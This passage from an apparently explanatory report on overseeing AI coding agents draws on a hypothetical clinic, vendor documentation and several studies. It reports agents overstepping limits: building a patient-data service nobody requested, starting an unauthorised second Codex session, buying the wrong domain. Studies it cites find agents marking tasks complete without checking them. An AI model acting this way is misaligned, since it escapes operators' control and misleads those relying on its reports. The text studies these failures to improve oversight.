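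Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader how to handle difficult cases. The airline example seems open to this criticism, since hardly anyone would defend inventing a dead relative. The clinic's agent had a harder problem because its idea was useful and legitimate, and it was wrong only in failing to ask.

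These rules matter more as companies sell agents that work continuously. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI described its "dots", always-on agents that take continuing responsibility for goals users give them. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), the dots keep looking for ways to help. Users define what a dot may do on its own and can add custom rules, and a separate check runs before it acts. An operator who gives such an agent only a goal should expect it to come up with projects.

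### How well agents keep to their scope

A published rule describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to CNA, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. The 2025 edition carried a similar warning.

The unrequested second Codex session described in OpenAI's July 2026 post is a partial example of the gap. Starting it arguably broke the rule OpenAI published in October 2025 against starting further agents without authorisation. OpenAI's low severity rating is reasonable for a temporary session, but an operator should still notice that the agent treated starting another agent as an ordinary way around an obstacle.

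Incidents like this and the gym booking show that agents can overreach, even on trivial errands, but an operator can't infer from them how often to expect it.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Tuquero that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions their instructions did not explicitly outline. Taken literally, this covers nearly everything an agent does, including routine searches and edits. It would be more useful to count the actions an agent took without asking when its mandate required it to ask. This requires a mandate, which is another reason to write one.

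Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University offers an explanation that fits many of the cases. Developers train these models to follow a user's instructions, which sometimes conflict with other things people expect, such as honesty or staying out of other people's systems. The user usually leaves those expectations unsaid. A mandate states some of them, although the benchmark case shows that a model may still follow a competing instruction.

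An operator can also run a small test of its own. The clinic could give the agent the same goal and mandate 20 times in a private copy of its systems, and count the runs in which the agent builds something without asking. Finding none would be encouraging but weak evidence, because an agent that overreaches in 14% of runs would still have about a one in 20 chance of producing that result. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, the clinic would need about 300 runs without overreach. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves in the copy as it would in the real system.

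### How 17 developers oversee their agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports what developers say they do to oversee agents, whereas much of the writing on oversight concerns what people ought to do. The three researchers, who work at Microsoft, interviewed 17 developers by video in July and August 2025, for about an hour each, and paid them $40 or the equivalent. They began with professional contacts and asked them to suggest others.

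The researchers wanted experienced users. All participants used agents for professional work at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Twelve worked at the researchers' own company. The researchers had not planned this, but developers elsewhere were reluctant to take part because of confidentiality agreements and competition between firms.

The interviewers let each person explain what oversight meant to them, then asked what that person did before, during and after an agent's work. Dhanorkar and colleagues sorted the answers into four forms of oversight.

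The first is control beforehand. Developers set the agent's degree of autonomy, forbade certain code libraries and maintained a file of standing instructions, which one developer called his most important asset. Another kept a list of things the agent must never delete. The effort they put into this varied widely, and some used the default settings. They based their restrictions on failures they had already met or could imagine, which is the weakness of any list of forbidden things. Several felt they had little control whatever they did. One developer's agent had come from another team, which had presumably also chosen the model.

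The second form is joint planning. The developer and the agent draft a plan, debate it and divide the task into pieces small enough to test separately. Some developers write the central piece of code themselves to show the agent what they want. One developer had learned from experience not to leave an agent alone, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it some hours later and make a different one elsewhere in the project. It is hard to know how much to specify. Developers said they often could not tell in advance what an agent would fail to infer, and at some point explaining takes more time than the agent saves.

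The third form, live monitoring, was rare. Most of the developers never deliberately read the agent's reasoning while it worked. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent "starts doing random things", including things he had not asked for. Correcting an agent midway often failed, so another developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

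The fourth form, review afterwards, took up most of the conversation. The developers relied on shortcuts, such as checking the plan instead of the work, trusting code that passed its tests, skimming, and deferring to the agent on unfamiliar subjects. Checking the plan instead of the work is a particular problem for mandates, because a person who approves a plan and later checks only the plan will miss whatever the agent added to it.

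Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. One company dominates the sample, and most participants worked for well-funded firms where the cost of running agents hardly mattered. The four forms partly reflect the order of the questions. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which probably explains why they saw so little need to watch the agents. The researchers plausibly expect less experienced users to have more trouble, but they did not interview any.

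Seventeen interviews cannot establish how common a habit is, and agents have changed a good deal since the summer of 2025. The study is more useful as a description of how oversight divides into control beforehand, joint planning, monitoring and review. The clinic did none of these. Its agent also worked unattended for a weekend, much longer than the jobs these developers described, so their relaxed attitude to live monitoring is a poor guide for the clinic.

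### How often the agent should ask

The simplest way to keep an agent within its mandate is to approve every step, but people stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives this as a reason not to draw a scope too narrowly, since requests to confirm trivial actions can get users into the habit of confirming everything.

Suppose the clinic's agent makes 300 tool calls over the weekend and the practice manager has to approve each one. At 15 seconds per request, that takes 75 minutes. Suppose only three of the requests matter: one to create the live database, one to copy the phone numbers into it and one to send the first message. If she reads one request in ten carefully and approves the rest without reading them carefully, she has about a 27% chance of carefully reading at least one of those three.

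Now suppose the agent asks only six times, including the three important requests, and she has a 90% chance of properly reading each one. Her chance of properly reading at least one of the three is 99.9%. These figures are invented, but the direction of the result does not depend on the exact numbers. The calculation also treats the requests as independent, whereas a tired person may skip several in a row.

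This depends on how the harness sorts the actions. If it classes two of the three important actions as routine, they never reach the manager, and her chance falls to 90%. If it misclassifies all three, she has no chance, however carefully she reads. Asking less often therefore makes the rules that decide when to ask more important.

Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that people review an agent's work more closely when more is at stake, though the study did not count approvals. One developer reads and approves every line of code that will join a larger system, because colleagues rely on him to know how it works. Another lets the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Both approaches seem sensible. The reminder service would have been hard to classify, because it might have looked like a prototype on Saturday and had real patients on its list by Sunday. A rule that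 takes effect when the software first reaches real people or uses real data would cover that change, unlike a setting chosen at the start of the project.

Automatic checks, such as Claude Code's classifier and the separate check on dots, can take over some of the reading, and they don't tire after hundreds of requests as human reviewers do. However, unless someone has given a general-purpose check the operator's own rules, it may allow an action that is harmless in most organisations but wrong in the operator's. For example, a bookshop and a clinic might both create a customer database, but only the clinic's would reveal who is seeing a doctor.

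The wording of a request also matters. A practice manager can learn almost nothing from a request to run a database command with a dozen settings, and she will probably approve it because the agent seems to know what it is doing. She is better able to judge a request to "put 1,900 patients' phone numbers in a new online database and text them every day until someone stops it". The agent writes that description, so it may be incomplete or wrong. The harness can add facts that do not depend on the agent's account, such as where the data will go and how many records there are.

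On a Saturday night she may not see the request. For anything in the "ask" rows of the table, silence should count as a refusal, and the agent can spend the rest of the weekend on the report. Some operators will be tempted to let the agent proceed if nobody objects within an hour. That keeps the work moving, but it treats an unread message as permission.

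## Giving the agent accounts and a budget, and recording what it builds

The clinic's draft mandate barred the agent from opening accounts. Until recently, few operators would have needed that clause, because a person usually filled in the sign-up page, entered a card number and copied a key from the website. At Listen Labs, staff still had to paste in the live keys for the payment and database services. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and sells domain names, announced on 30 April that agents could now do these jobs themselves, through a protocol it designed with the payments company Stripe.

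### From an empty folder to a live website

A person first installs Stripe's command-line program, signs in to Stripe and starts a project, which groups together everything one app uses. Then they tell the agent what to build. In Cloudflare's description, the rest goes like this:

1. Discovery. The agent runs a command that returns a catalogue of services, such as databases, hosting and domain names. It chooses among them to suit the request, and the user need not have heard of any of the companies.
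2. Attestation. When the agent asks for a Cloudflare service, Stripe vouches to Cloudflare for the identity of the user who signed in at the start.
3. Account creation. If that user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one on the spot. If it has one, the user sees a page asking whether to grant access. Cloudflare then issues an API token, a secret string that works as a key to the account, and Stripe's program stores it where the agent can use it.
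4. Payment token. For anything with a price, Stripe sends Cloudflare a token that it can charge in place of the card. The agent never sees the card number.
5. Domain purchase. The agent registers a web address through the same program.
6. Deployment. The agent uses the API token to put the app online, and the app runs at the new address.

Any platform with signed-in users can take Stripe's place in this sequence, vouching for those users and opening Cloudflare accounts on their behalf. An operator may therefore find the same arrangement inside a coding tool.

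The agent got the fifth step wrong in Cloudflare's own video, according to a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains*. The prompt asked for superseal.club, but the agent bought superseal.cc. The protocol would not have flagged the mistake, because the sign-in and the payment both worked.

### What a person still has to accept

A person must accept Cloudflare's terms of service, sign in to Stripe, add a payment method if the account has none, and grant access if a Cloudflare account already exists. InfoQ also lists decisions about merging code as a person's job. A team that uses pull requests will still make those decisions, but in Cloudflare's description the agent goes straight from writing the app to deploying it, with no merge.

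All of these steps can happen before the agent has come up with the app, and none of them requires anyone to consider whether the app is a good idea. Stripe's documentation advises users to sign in, link their provider accounts and add a payment method before starting the agent, so that no browser windows interrupt the work. A linked account stays authorised until someone removes it, and later projects can reuse it. Suppose the clinic had linked an account with a database company in spring to build a page of opening hours. In autumn, its agent could create a database of phone numbers there without anyone accepting anything further.

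By November 2026 the catalogue had more than 60 providers. Since April, Stripe has also added spending limits that users can set for each provider, a single view of a project's costs across all providers, and named environments that keep the credentials for development, staging and production separate.

One weakness of these controls is that agents use the same commands as people, including the one that changes the spending limit. Stripe's reference page for that command, *projects billing*, doesn't mention any confirmation by a person. From the first day, the harness should refuse the command when the agent requests it, unless the operator has tested it and found that a person must confirm the change.

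PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity* (2026) reported that in August Cloudflare announced another product, Wallets, to help agents on its platform make purchases. Wallets is meant to give an agent a balance in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) found that users could only claim a name for their wallet so far, and that the planned controls limit individual payments but not a series of payments.

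### What a $100 cap limits

By default, Stripe lets an agent spend up to $100 a month with each provider. An operator could easily mistake this limit for the agent's total monthly budget. In Stripe's own example, three providers charge a total of $300.

An app that needs hosting, a database, text messages, email, analytics and a login system might use six providers. Each can charge up to $100 a month, so if nobody looks at the bills for five months, the total could reach $3,000. The clinic's draft mandate allowed $200 in total, which three providers could exceed in the first month. If the agent used all 60 providers in the catalogue, they could charge up to $6,000 a month.

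Stripe suggests capping the total by giving each provider its own limit, so that the limits add up to the budget. This works only for providers the operator has thought of, because any other provider gets the general limit. The clinic could set the general limit to $10 and allow one messaging company $150. Using five more providers would then bring the agent's maximum spending to $200 a month.

The cap works well for ordinary accidents. Prisma, a database company in the catalogue, explains that Stripe enforces the limit on the payment token, so it covers extra usage as well as the subscription. If an upgrade would exceed the limit, Stripe rejects it before anything changes. InfoQ cites a developer, Patrick Hughes, who imagines an agent stuck in a loop, repeating a paid request all night and turning a $5 task into a $400 bill. With the default cap, a single provider could charge only $100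 of that. Hughes also recommends a cap for each run, a log of spending, a label on every payment request so that the provider charges a repeated request only once, and a way to stop the agent that works faster than the agent does.

A spending cap limits what the operator pays, not what other people lose. At 100 bytes each, the 1,900 names and phone numbers in the clinic's leaking database would take up 190 kilobytes, less than 0.04% of the half gibibyte of storage in Prisma's free plan. The database could therefore have cost nothing, and Stripe asks for a payment method only for paid plans. One commenter quoted by InfoQ joked that having to register domains by hand had been limiting his ability to commit fraud. A fraudulent website can cost its victims their savings while its owner pays for a domain and a few months of hosting.

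The draft mandate's limit on data would have protected the patients, whatever the database cost.

### Whose name the agent acts under

In Cloudflare's protocol, Stripe vouches for the user, and the agent has no identity of its own. This makes the account's owner obvious, but nothing in the protocol, as Cloudflare describes it, marks a purchase as the agent's. If the practice manager had signed in, a database that her agent created on Saturday would look like one she had created herself.

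An operator should also check who owns each new account, and make sure that a person can sign in to it directly and close it without the agent's help. A commenter quoted by InfoQ recalled that the hosting company Fly.io used to open accounts for its customers at Sentry, an error-tracking service, and that customers could reach those accounts only through Fly.io.

The alternative is to give the agent an account or key in its own name. The clinic could then cut off the agent without locking out the practice manager, and give it fewer permissions than she has. It could also tell their actions apart in the logs, and enforce a rule that whoever gave the agent a task may not be the only person to approve the result. The clinic would still have to name a person responsible for the account, because a separate account doesn't establish who answers for what the agent does.

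Coding tools currently mix the two approaches. Farrag and Saber (2026) compared the documentation of four tools in *Where Accountability Lives*. GitHub's Copilot agent appears as the author of its commits, with the person who assigned the task as co-author and a link to the session log. Cognition's agent, Devin, also commits under its own name. Claude Code replies in code reviews from the user's GitHub account, with a label in the text. It also adds a line to each commit naming the model as co-author, but users can turn this off.

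Cursor signs its cloud agents' commits so that GitHub marks them as coming from Cursor, but its documentation doesn't make clear whether the agent or the person counts as the author. Cursor also offers the strongest form of identity in the study, a signed token that other services can check. The token identifies a particular run of the agent and expires after five minutes. It is attached to the agent's outgoing requests, so someone reading the code later won't find it.

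### Standards for agent identity

In the pages that Farrag and Saber collected, neither GitHub nor the Git project, which maintains the most common software for tracking code changes, had defined a standard way to mark a commit as an agent's work. Each agent company uses its own method, so an operator with agents from three companies has three kinds of record to reconcile.

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) drafted a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, for the NCCoE, the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, they ask how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that can enter company systems and act with little supervision. They start from the methods organisations already use to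 manage access for people and ordinary software. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* says the next step is a demonstration with products already on sale, leading to a practical guide.

The paper also covers auditing, non-repudiation (making it hard to deny an action afterwards) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text the agent will read). Project Navi, a company that responded to the paper, proposed separating three roles. An untrusted agent makes requests, a hardened broker handles them, and only a third program can carry out privileged actions. The process also requires a person's consent.

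NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an announcement of a talk by one of the paper's four authors on 10 November. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. Until the guide is published, operators have to choose their own rules, and giving each agent its own identity, with a named person responsible for it, seems the better default.

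### What the tools record about checking

A good identity system shows who acted but not whether anyone checked the result, which is the main subject of Farrag and Saber's study. They start with a case where a developer approves an agent's change and the change later fails. They then ask who was responsible for catching the fault and what record shows whether anyone tried.

To find out, they archived 121 documents, of which 107 were distinct. The collection covers four tools (Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), the controls that GitHub applies to any code proposed to it, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They divided the work into nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running automated checks, review, approval, merging and deployment. For these events they compared the documents on five dimensions:

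- authority: who may act
- execution: who acted, and under which recorded identity
- verification: who must check, and whether the software forces the check
- consequence: whom the provider's terms make responsible for the output
- record: what trace the event leaves, and for how long

Several providers' terms make the user responsible for checking what the agent produces, but Farrag and Saber found no artefact recording that the user had done so in any of the 36 combinations of tool and event. GitHub's audit log, for example, records that someone submitted a review, but not whether the review approved the change or what the reviewer looked at. GitHub keeps those entries for 180 days. Seven months after a merge, the clinic could not use the log to find out who had endorsed a change.

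Even before agents existed, approvals recorded little about a reviewer's thinking, as Farrag and Saber acknowledge. Now software can give the approval. Cursor has a feature that estimates the risk of a pull request and approves it if the risk is below a level the user has set. Farrag and Saber found nothing in the documented record that distinguishes such an approval from a person's. On 1 September GitHub announced that customers could let its review agent approve changes too, an option that is off by default.

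Where the software does force a check, the operator can usually remove it. Farrag and Saber counted 15 mechanisms that block work until a check has taken place, and someone can switch on, switch off or bypass 13 of them. The vendors state the default setting for only six of the 15.

The main finding is a claim that something is absent, and such claims are easy to get wrong. Farrag and Saber made eight narrower claims of this kind, and readers who had not made them refuted five. For example, Farrag recorded that nothing in Claude Code's documentation prevented a merge, but Saber read every page and found that, in its automatic mode, Claude Code by default blocks merging a pull request that no human has approved. The other three claims survived, one with a material qualification. The main finding was not formally tested in the same way, though Saber's full reading supported it. The two researchers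 tell readers to keep in mind that only three of the eight narrower claims survived when judging the main one. A single counterexample would refute it, and they have published the archive so that anyone can look for one.

The study is a preprint (second version, September 2026) and has not been peer reviewed. Farrag did most of the classification alone, and an independent coder who repeated 25 of his decisions agreed on 23. More importantly, the documents show what vendors publish, and teams may keep better records than their tools do. Farrag and Saber cite one study of repositories, by Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand. Of the merged pull requests, 15.4% showed explicit involvement by a reviewer and 5.5% showed no visible trace of interaction. Someone may still have read the code in that 5.5% without leaving a record.

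### What a signature proves

Farrag and Saber left GitHub's pages on build provenance out of their collection. Including them would probably not have changed the result, because the main provenance standards address a different problem, which is whether the software someone receives is the software its makers built.

With in-toto, each step in making a program, such as building or packaging it, produces a signed record of its inputs and outputs. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, sets graded requirements for records of how a program was built. Sigstore lets people and automated systems sign software under an identity such as an email address, and keeps a public log of the signatures. According to Farrag and Saber, these show that a step ran and which named identity ran it, but none shows that a person reviewed the change.

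If the clinic had used all three, it could have shown after the leak that its own build system had produced the program on the server from a particular version of the code on Saturday afternoon, and that nobody had replaced the file since. That would help an investigator rule out a tampered copy. But the signatures would not have covered the database's settings, so they would all have been valid even while the database was open. If the agent had signed under the practice manager's identity, the record would also have named her, although she had never seen the code.

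A team can have a reviewer sign a statement that they have read the change. The signature doesn't prove that they read it, but the step is worth adding because it gives a named person something to lose by signing carelessly.

### How often work ends without a check

The missing record would matter less if agents reliably tested their own work. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026), both at Intel, tried to measure whether they do. They analysed 45 sessions in which Khan had used Copilot's agent in a code editor between April and October 2026. They split the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next, and 893 of these included changes to code. They counted an episode as unverified if the agent made no independent check after its last edit. They defined checks broadly, including tests, compiling, running the changed program and opening the page in a browser.

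Their software classed 224 of the 893 episodes, or 25.1%, as unverified. Khan then examined 30 episodes with each label, without relying on the software's verdict, and agreed with 25 of the "unverified" labels and 29 of the "verified" ones. To correct the estimate, they multiplied the first group by its share of correct labels and added the unverified episodes hidden in the second:

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 0.234

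About 23.4% of code-changing episodes ended unverified (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). The agent's to-do lists were even less reliable. Of the 322 items it marked complete after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark.

These figures come from one developer using one product, and Khan judged the accuracy of rules he had helped to write. They also depend heavily on how verification is defined. An early version of the rules gave 42.1%, mainly because it left out informal ways of checking. The remaining errors run in both directions. Khan may have tested some changes by hand, which the logs would not show, and a failed test can count as verification because the software detects only that a check ran, not whether it passed. Like Farrag and Saber's study, the paper is a preprint. It is decent evidence that an agent often reports work as done without checking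 it, but weak evidence of how often this happens to other developers.

The logs also show why an operator should record things as they happen. Khan and K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which one session used a file that the other had written. Half of this reuse came more than 8.8 days after the file was written. When they paired sessions that followed each other within ten minutes, they found only six of the 24 pairs. Someone at the clinic would probably fail to work out from dates alone which session had produced a file.

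### A register of what the agent has built

An operator can fill most of these gaps with a spreadsheet. Every artefact that outlasts the session that made it gets an entry listing its human owner, its purpose, the instruction that led to it, the agent and model that made it, the data it holds, its credentials, its cost and its expiry date. Khan and K S suggest asking what independent evidence shows that an agent's change works, and whether that evidence is newer than the change, which is a good reason to record the last check as well.

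This is how the entry for the reminder service might have looked on Monday morning, three weeks before the leak:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Nobody yet. Keep it switched off until the practice manager accepts it under her own name |
| Purpose | Text patients before their appointments so that fewer of them miss one |
| Instruction | "Cut missed appointments from 12% to 8%." Nobody asked for a text service |
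| Agent and model | The clinic's agent, with the exact model version and the number of Saturday's session |
| Data held | 1,900 patients' phone numbers, copied from the clinic's records |
| Credentials | One key for the database and one for the messaging company, both in the clinic's password manager |
| Cost | Database free; $95 each time it texts all 1,900 patients |
| Last check | The agent sent itself a test message on Sunday. No person has checked who can read the database |
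| Expiry | Today at 9 a.m. without an owner; 90 days after acceptance with one |

The owner line would have helped most. If the clinic lets nothing run without an owner, an empty line is reason enough to switch the service off. The owner has to be a named person, because a patient or regulator cannot question "the IT team". When the expiry date arrives, somebody has to decide again whether to keep the service running, which also helps the clinic find services whose owner has left.

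The register should include the instruction word for word. A summary such as "reminder service for the practice manager" would suggest that she had asked for it, and after the leak nobody could easily show that she hadn't.

The entry should record where the clinic keeps its credentials, but never the keys themselves. Khan and K S found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 log records, across 16 of the 45 sessions. The agent had repeated secrets in its messages and put them into commands. An operator who keeps session logs to support the register therefore has to protect those logs as carefully as the keys. When a user removes a service through Stripe's program, copies of its credentials stay in local files until the user deletes or overwrites them. Stripe tells users to replace a leaked key immediately.

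The agent can draft each entry, and the harness can fill in the model, the session and the time. The harness should add an artefact only after the system confirms that it exists. In Khan's sessions, 40 of 3,548 requested edits never succeeded, and a register built from requests would have listed all 40. Stripe's program can also list every project on an account and the services in each, but only those set up through Stripe.

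Leaving the register to the agent would defeat its purpose, since the agent might not mention the artefacts that matter most. OpenAI's agents are unlikely to have registered their message board. Somebody should compare the register with the accounts themselves each month, because the bills would not show anything free, possibly including the clinic's database.

A line for the last check can easily become a box that people tick. Farrag and Saber mention the view that a compulsory record of checking is evidence of compliance but little evidence of judgement. That is fair for a tick box, but less true if the owner has to write what they looked at and what they found. To complete such a record, the practice manager would have had to find out who could read the database before she accepted the reminder service.

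## Reviewing more code than people can read

An owner who has to write down what they checked needs time to check it, but agents produce code much faster than people can read it. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software engineering (SE) agents, 18 of whom also use such agents in their daily work. One said that a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that "there is really no way to read it."

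At an assumed 300 lines an hour, 10,000 lines take 33 hours to read and 20,000 take 67. According to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), developers spend 10% to 15% of their time on code review, which is four to six hours of a 40-hour week. Reading one such week of commits would therefore take all the review time of six to 17 developers. Doubling the reading speed would halve those numbers without solving the problem. The developer didn't say how many people had made the commits, so a large team might still manage, but a clinic with one part-time programmer could not.

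In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Only 7% reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-generated code roughly the same way as others.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

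By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. AI probably doesn't account for the whole rise. He et al. link a 1.46-fold increase to AI in their main estimate, which allows for changes that affected everyone in the same month.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were contributing, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled, and the company coped mainly by handing review to software:

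| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

If all these figures start from the same months, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of a total 3.1 times as large. The number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, so people at the company were doing more careful reviewing than before, but the total number of pull requests had grown much faster.

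The share of pull requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and so did the share that reverted an earlier change. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the week after opening an AI-written pull request than in the week after opening any other, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same margin.

He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. If human reviewers had been stopping large numbers of serious faults and had then stepped back, developers would probably have had to undo more changes. The rates don't establish much more than that. A merge rate is a weak measure of quality once software gives some of the approvals. With three times as many changes, a steady revert rate means three times as many reverts. And people revert a change only after they notice a problem, so the clinic's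 reminder service would have counted as a success by both measures for three weeks.

Studies of public code give mixed evidence on how often people skip review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with such a trace. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the code than on whether AI wrote it. Among "fleet operators", a label that suggests people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agents came into use.

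Two studies of software projects appear to conflict. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in the median project, almost everything merged had been reviewed, whether a person or an agent wrote it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI's help closed without explicit review. The results may differ because the studies sampled different projects or defined review differently.

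### What people learned by reading code

Even before agents, reviewers caught fewer bugs than developers expected, according to Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study of code review at Microsoft. Developers there mainly hoped to find defects, but reviews did more to spread knowledge of the code and suggest better solutions. Czerwonka and colleagues, also drawing on Microsoft's experience, titled their 2015 paper *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*. But in 2014, McIntosh and colleagues found that parts of the open-source projects Qt, VTK and ITK with less review and less discussion tended to have more defects after release. These findings are compatible if review helps in ways other than spotting bugs, for example because programmers take more care when they know a colleague will look.

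Spreading knowledge matters more when an agent wrote the code, because the code may have no human author who understands it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand code that an agent writes for them in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. One group used an agent that edited their files. The other used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, everyone answered 12 questions about their own code, such as what a piece of it was for and what would happen if it changed. Then they added features without the agent's help.

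Students who used the agent finished the game faster and more accurately, but they did much worse on the questions. They were also not much better at adding features, although they started from a more complete game. With the agent, students who knew little about web development built games as good as those of students who knew a lot, but understood their own games less well. A working product is therefore weak evidence that the person who submitted it could explain it.

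Students who reviewed the agent's edits, accepting them one file at a time, still scored lower on average than the chatbot group. They answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes by just typing the next request. These two groups are tiny (seven and six people) and can overlap, and the careful reviewers knew more to begin with.

Balepur and colleagues studied only students, one small game and an older model, GPT-4.1, and they did not tell the students that questions would follow. A professional who expects to maintain the code may read it more closely, but professionals also face programs far longer than a game of tic-tac-toe.

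Lyu and colleagues use the term "comprehension debt" for code that a team knowingly accepts before anyone can explain it or change it safely. One of their interviewees, under pressure to deliver, compared such code to a landmine that might eventually explode. Some teams ask an agent to repair code that nobody understands and then rerun the old tests. In Lyu and colleagues' survey of 80 other agent builders, 54% rated this approach effective, the lowest share for any of the 12 practices surveyed.

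### Deciding what people should read

Developers disagree about how much code to read. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), which compares the writings of four practitioners, contains both "I'm not shipping code I don't understand" and "These days I don't read much code anymore". Either habit can be sensible, depending on what the code can do.

Reading every line suits small pieces of code where one mistake could do serious harm, such as the rule for who can open a patient database or the command that deletes old records. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) objects that if people insist on reading everything, agents can produce no more than people can review. That is true, but an operator may accept that limit. A team with six hours a week for review could tell its agents to submit at most 1,800 lines. The agents might well need less code than they would otherwise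 write. The developer with 20,000 lines to read had also found the same thousand lines in two places and a function that nothing used. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, agent users with shorter programs tended to understand them better, though Balepur and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

For a larger program made of ordinary parts, a reviewer can get by with reading the plan and the interfaces, where the program connects to something outside itself. The reminder service has four interfaces: it reads the appointment records, fills a database, sends requests to a messaging company and reaches patients' phones. A person can examine all four in an hour or two without opening most of the code. An agent may have added a connection that is not in the plan, so the reviewer should take the list of interfaces from the accounts and the harness's logs.

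### Sorting changes by risk

Most organisations will want to read some changes closely and others hardly at all. In the survey of 200 developers, half said they required extra human review for high-risk changes. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, turns the idea into explicit rules for banks and other regulated businesses. The rules use four facts about a task: whether it affects a function that a regulator wants people to oversee, how close it is to customers, whether the business can reverse it, and whether it involves personal data. They produce three tiers:

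- For a function that a regulator wants people to oversee, such as approving loans, a person approves the approach before the agent writes anything and approves again before deployment.
- For code that customers use directly, the agent builds and tests on its own and a person approves deployment. The same applies to code that supports customers indirectly, if it involves personal data or the business can't reverse its effects.
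- For everything else, the agent can build and deploy while software watches for trouble.

The reminder service deals directly with patients, so it would fall into the middle tier unless a health regulator had singled out such services. Someone would have had to approve it before the first text went out, which is a large improvement on what happened. But nobody would have had to approve the idea, and the service would already have been finished and working when it came up for approval.

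Kang claims that a riskier task never gets less oversight under these rules and that doubtful cases go to the strictest tier. The published procedure does not quite guarantee either, because it applies the rule for customer-facing code before checking how confident the classification is. An internal task classified with low confidence goes to the strictest tier, but a customer-facing task classified with equally low confidence goes only to the middle one. The check for code that connects to a regulated function also comes too late. Moving the confidence check and the regulated-function check to the top would fix this.

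The scheme's treatment of internal tools is a bigger gap for the clinic. Code that uses personal data needs a person's approval only if it also has some connection to customers, so an internal tool that copied patients' phone numbers into a new database could pass without anyone approving it. A clinic that adopts the scheme should require a person to approve anything that uses patient data or has effects the clinic can't reverse.

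Kang estimates that businesses would keep 84% to 97% of their agents' speed. Kang calculated this range from assumed figures, without data from any business that has tried the scheme. In the middle case, 70% of tasks keep 98% of their speed, 20% keep 85% and 10% keep 55%, which averages 91%. An organisation where most code handles personal data would have far fewer tasks in the fast tier, so it should expect a lower figure.

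A system that sorts changes by risk fails badly when it puts a dangerous change in too low a tier, because the change then skips the checks meant for it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this as potentially the critical drawback of the approach and suggests monitoring the classifications continuously. A team could do this by having someone thoroughly review 20 randomly chosen changes from the lowest tier each month.

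Teams already seem to decide informally which kinds of change to review. Among the projects in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that merge some changes without review, the unreviewed share of agents' work was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For human work, the share ranged only from 8% to 14%. A team that relies on tests instead of reading the code has a good reason to read the tests, even if they look safe to skip because customers never use them, since a bad test can let faults through in the rest of the code.

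### Review by a second agent

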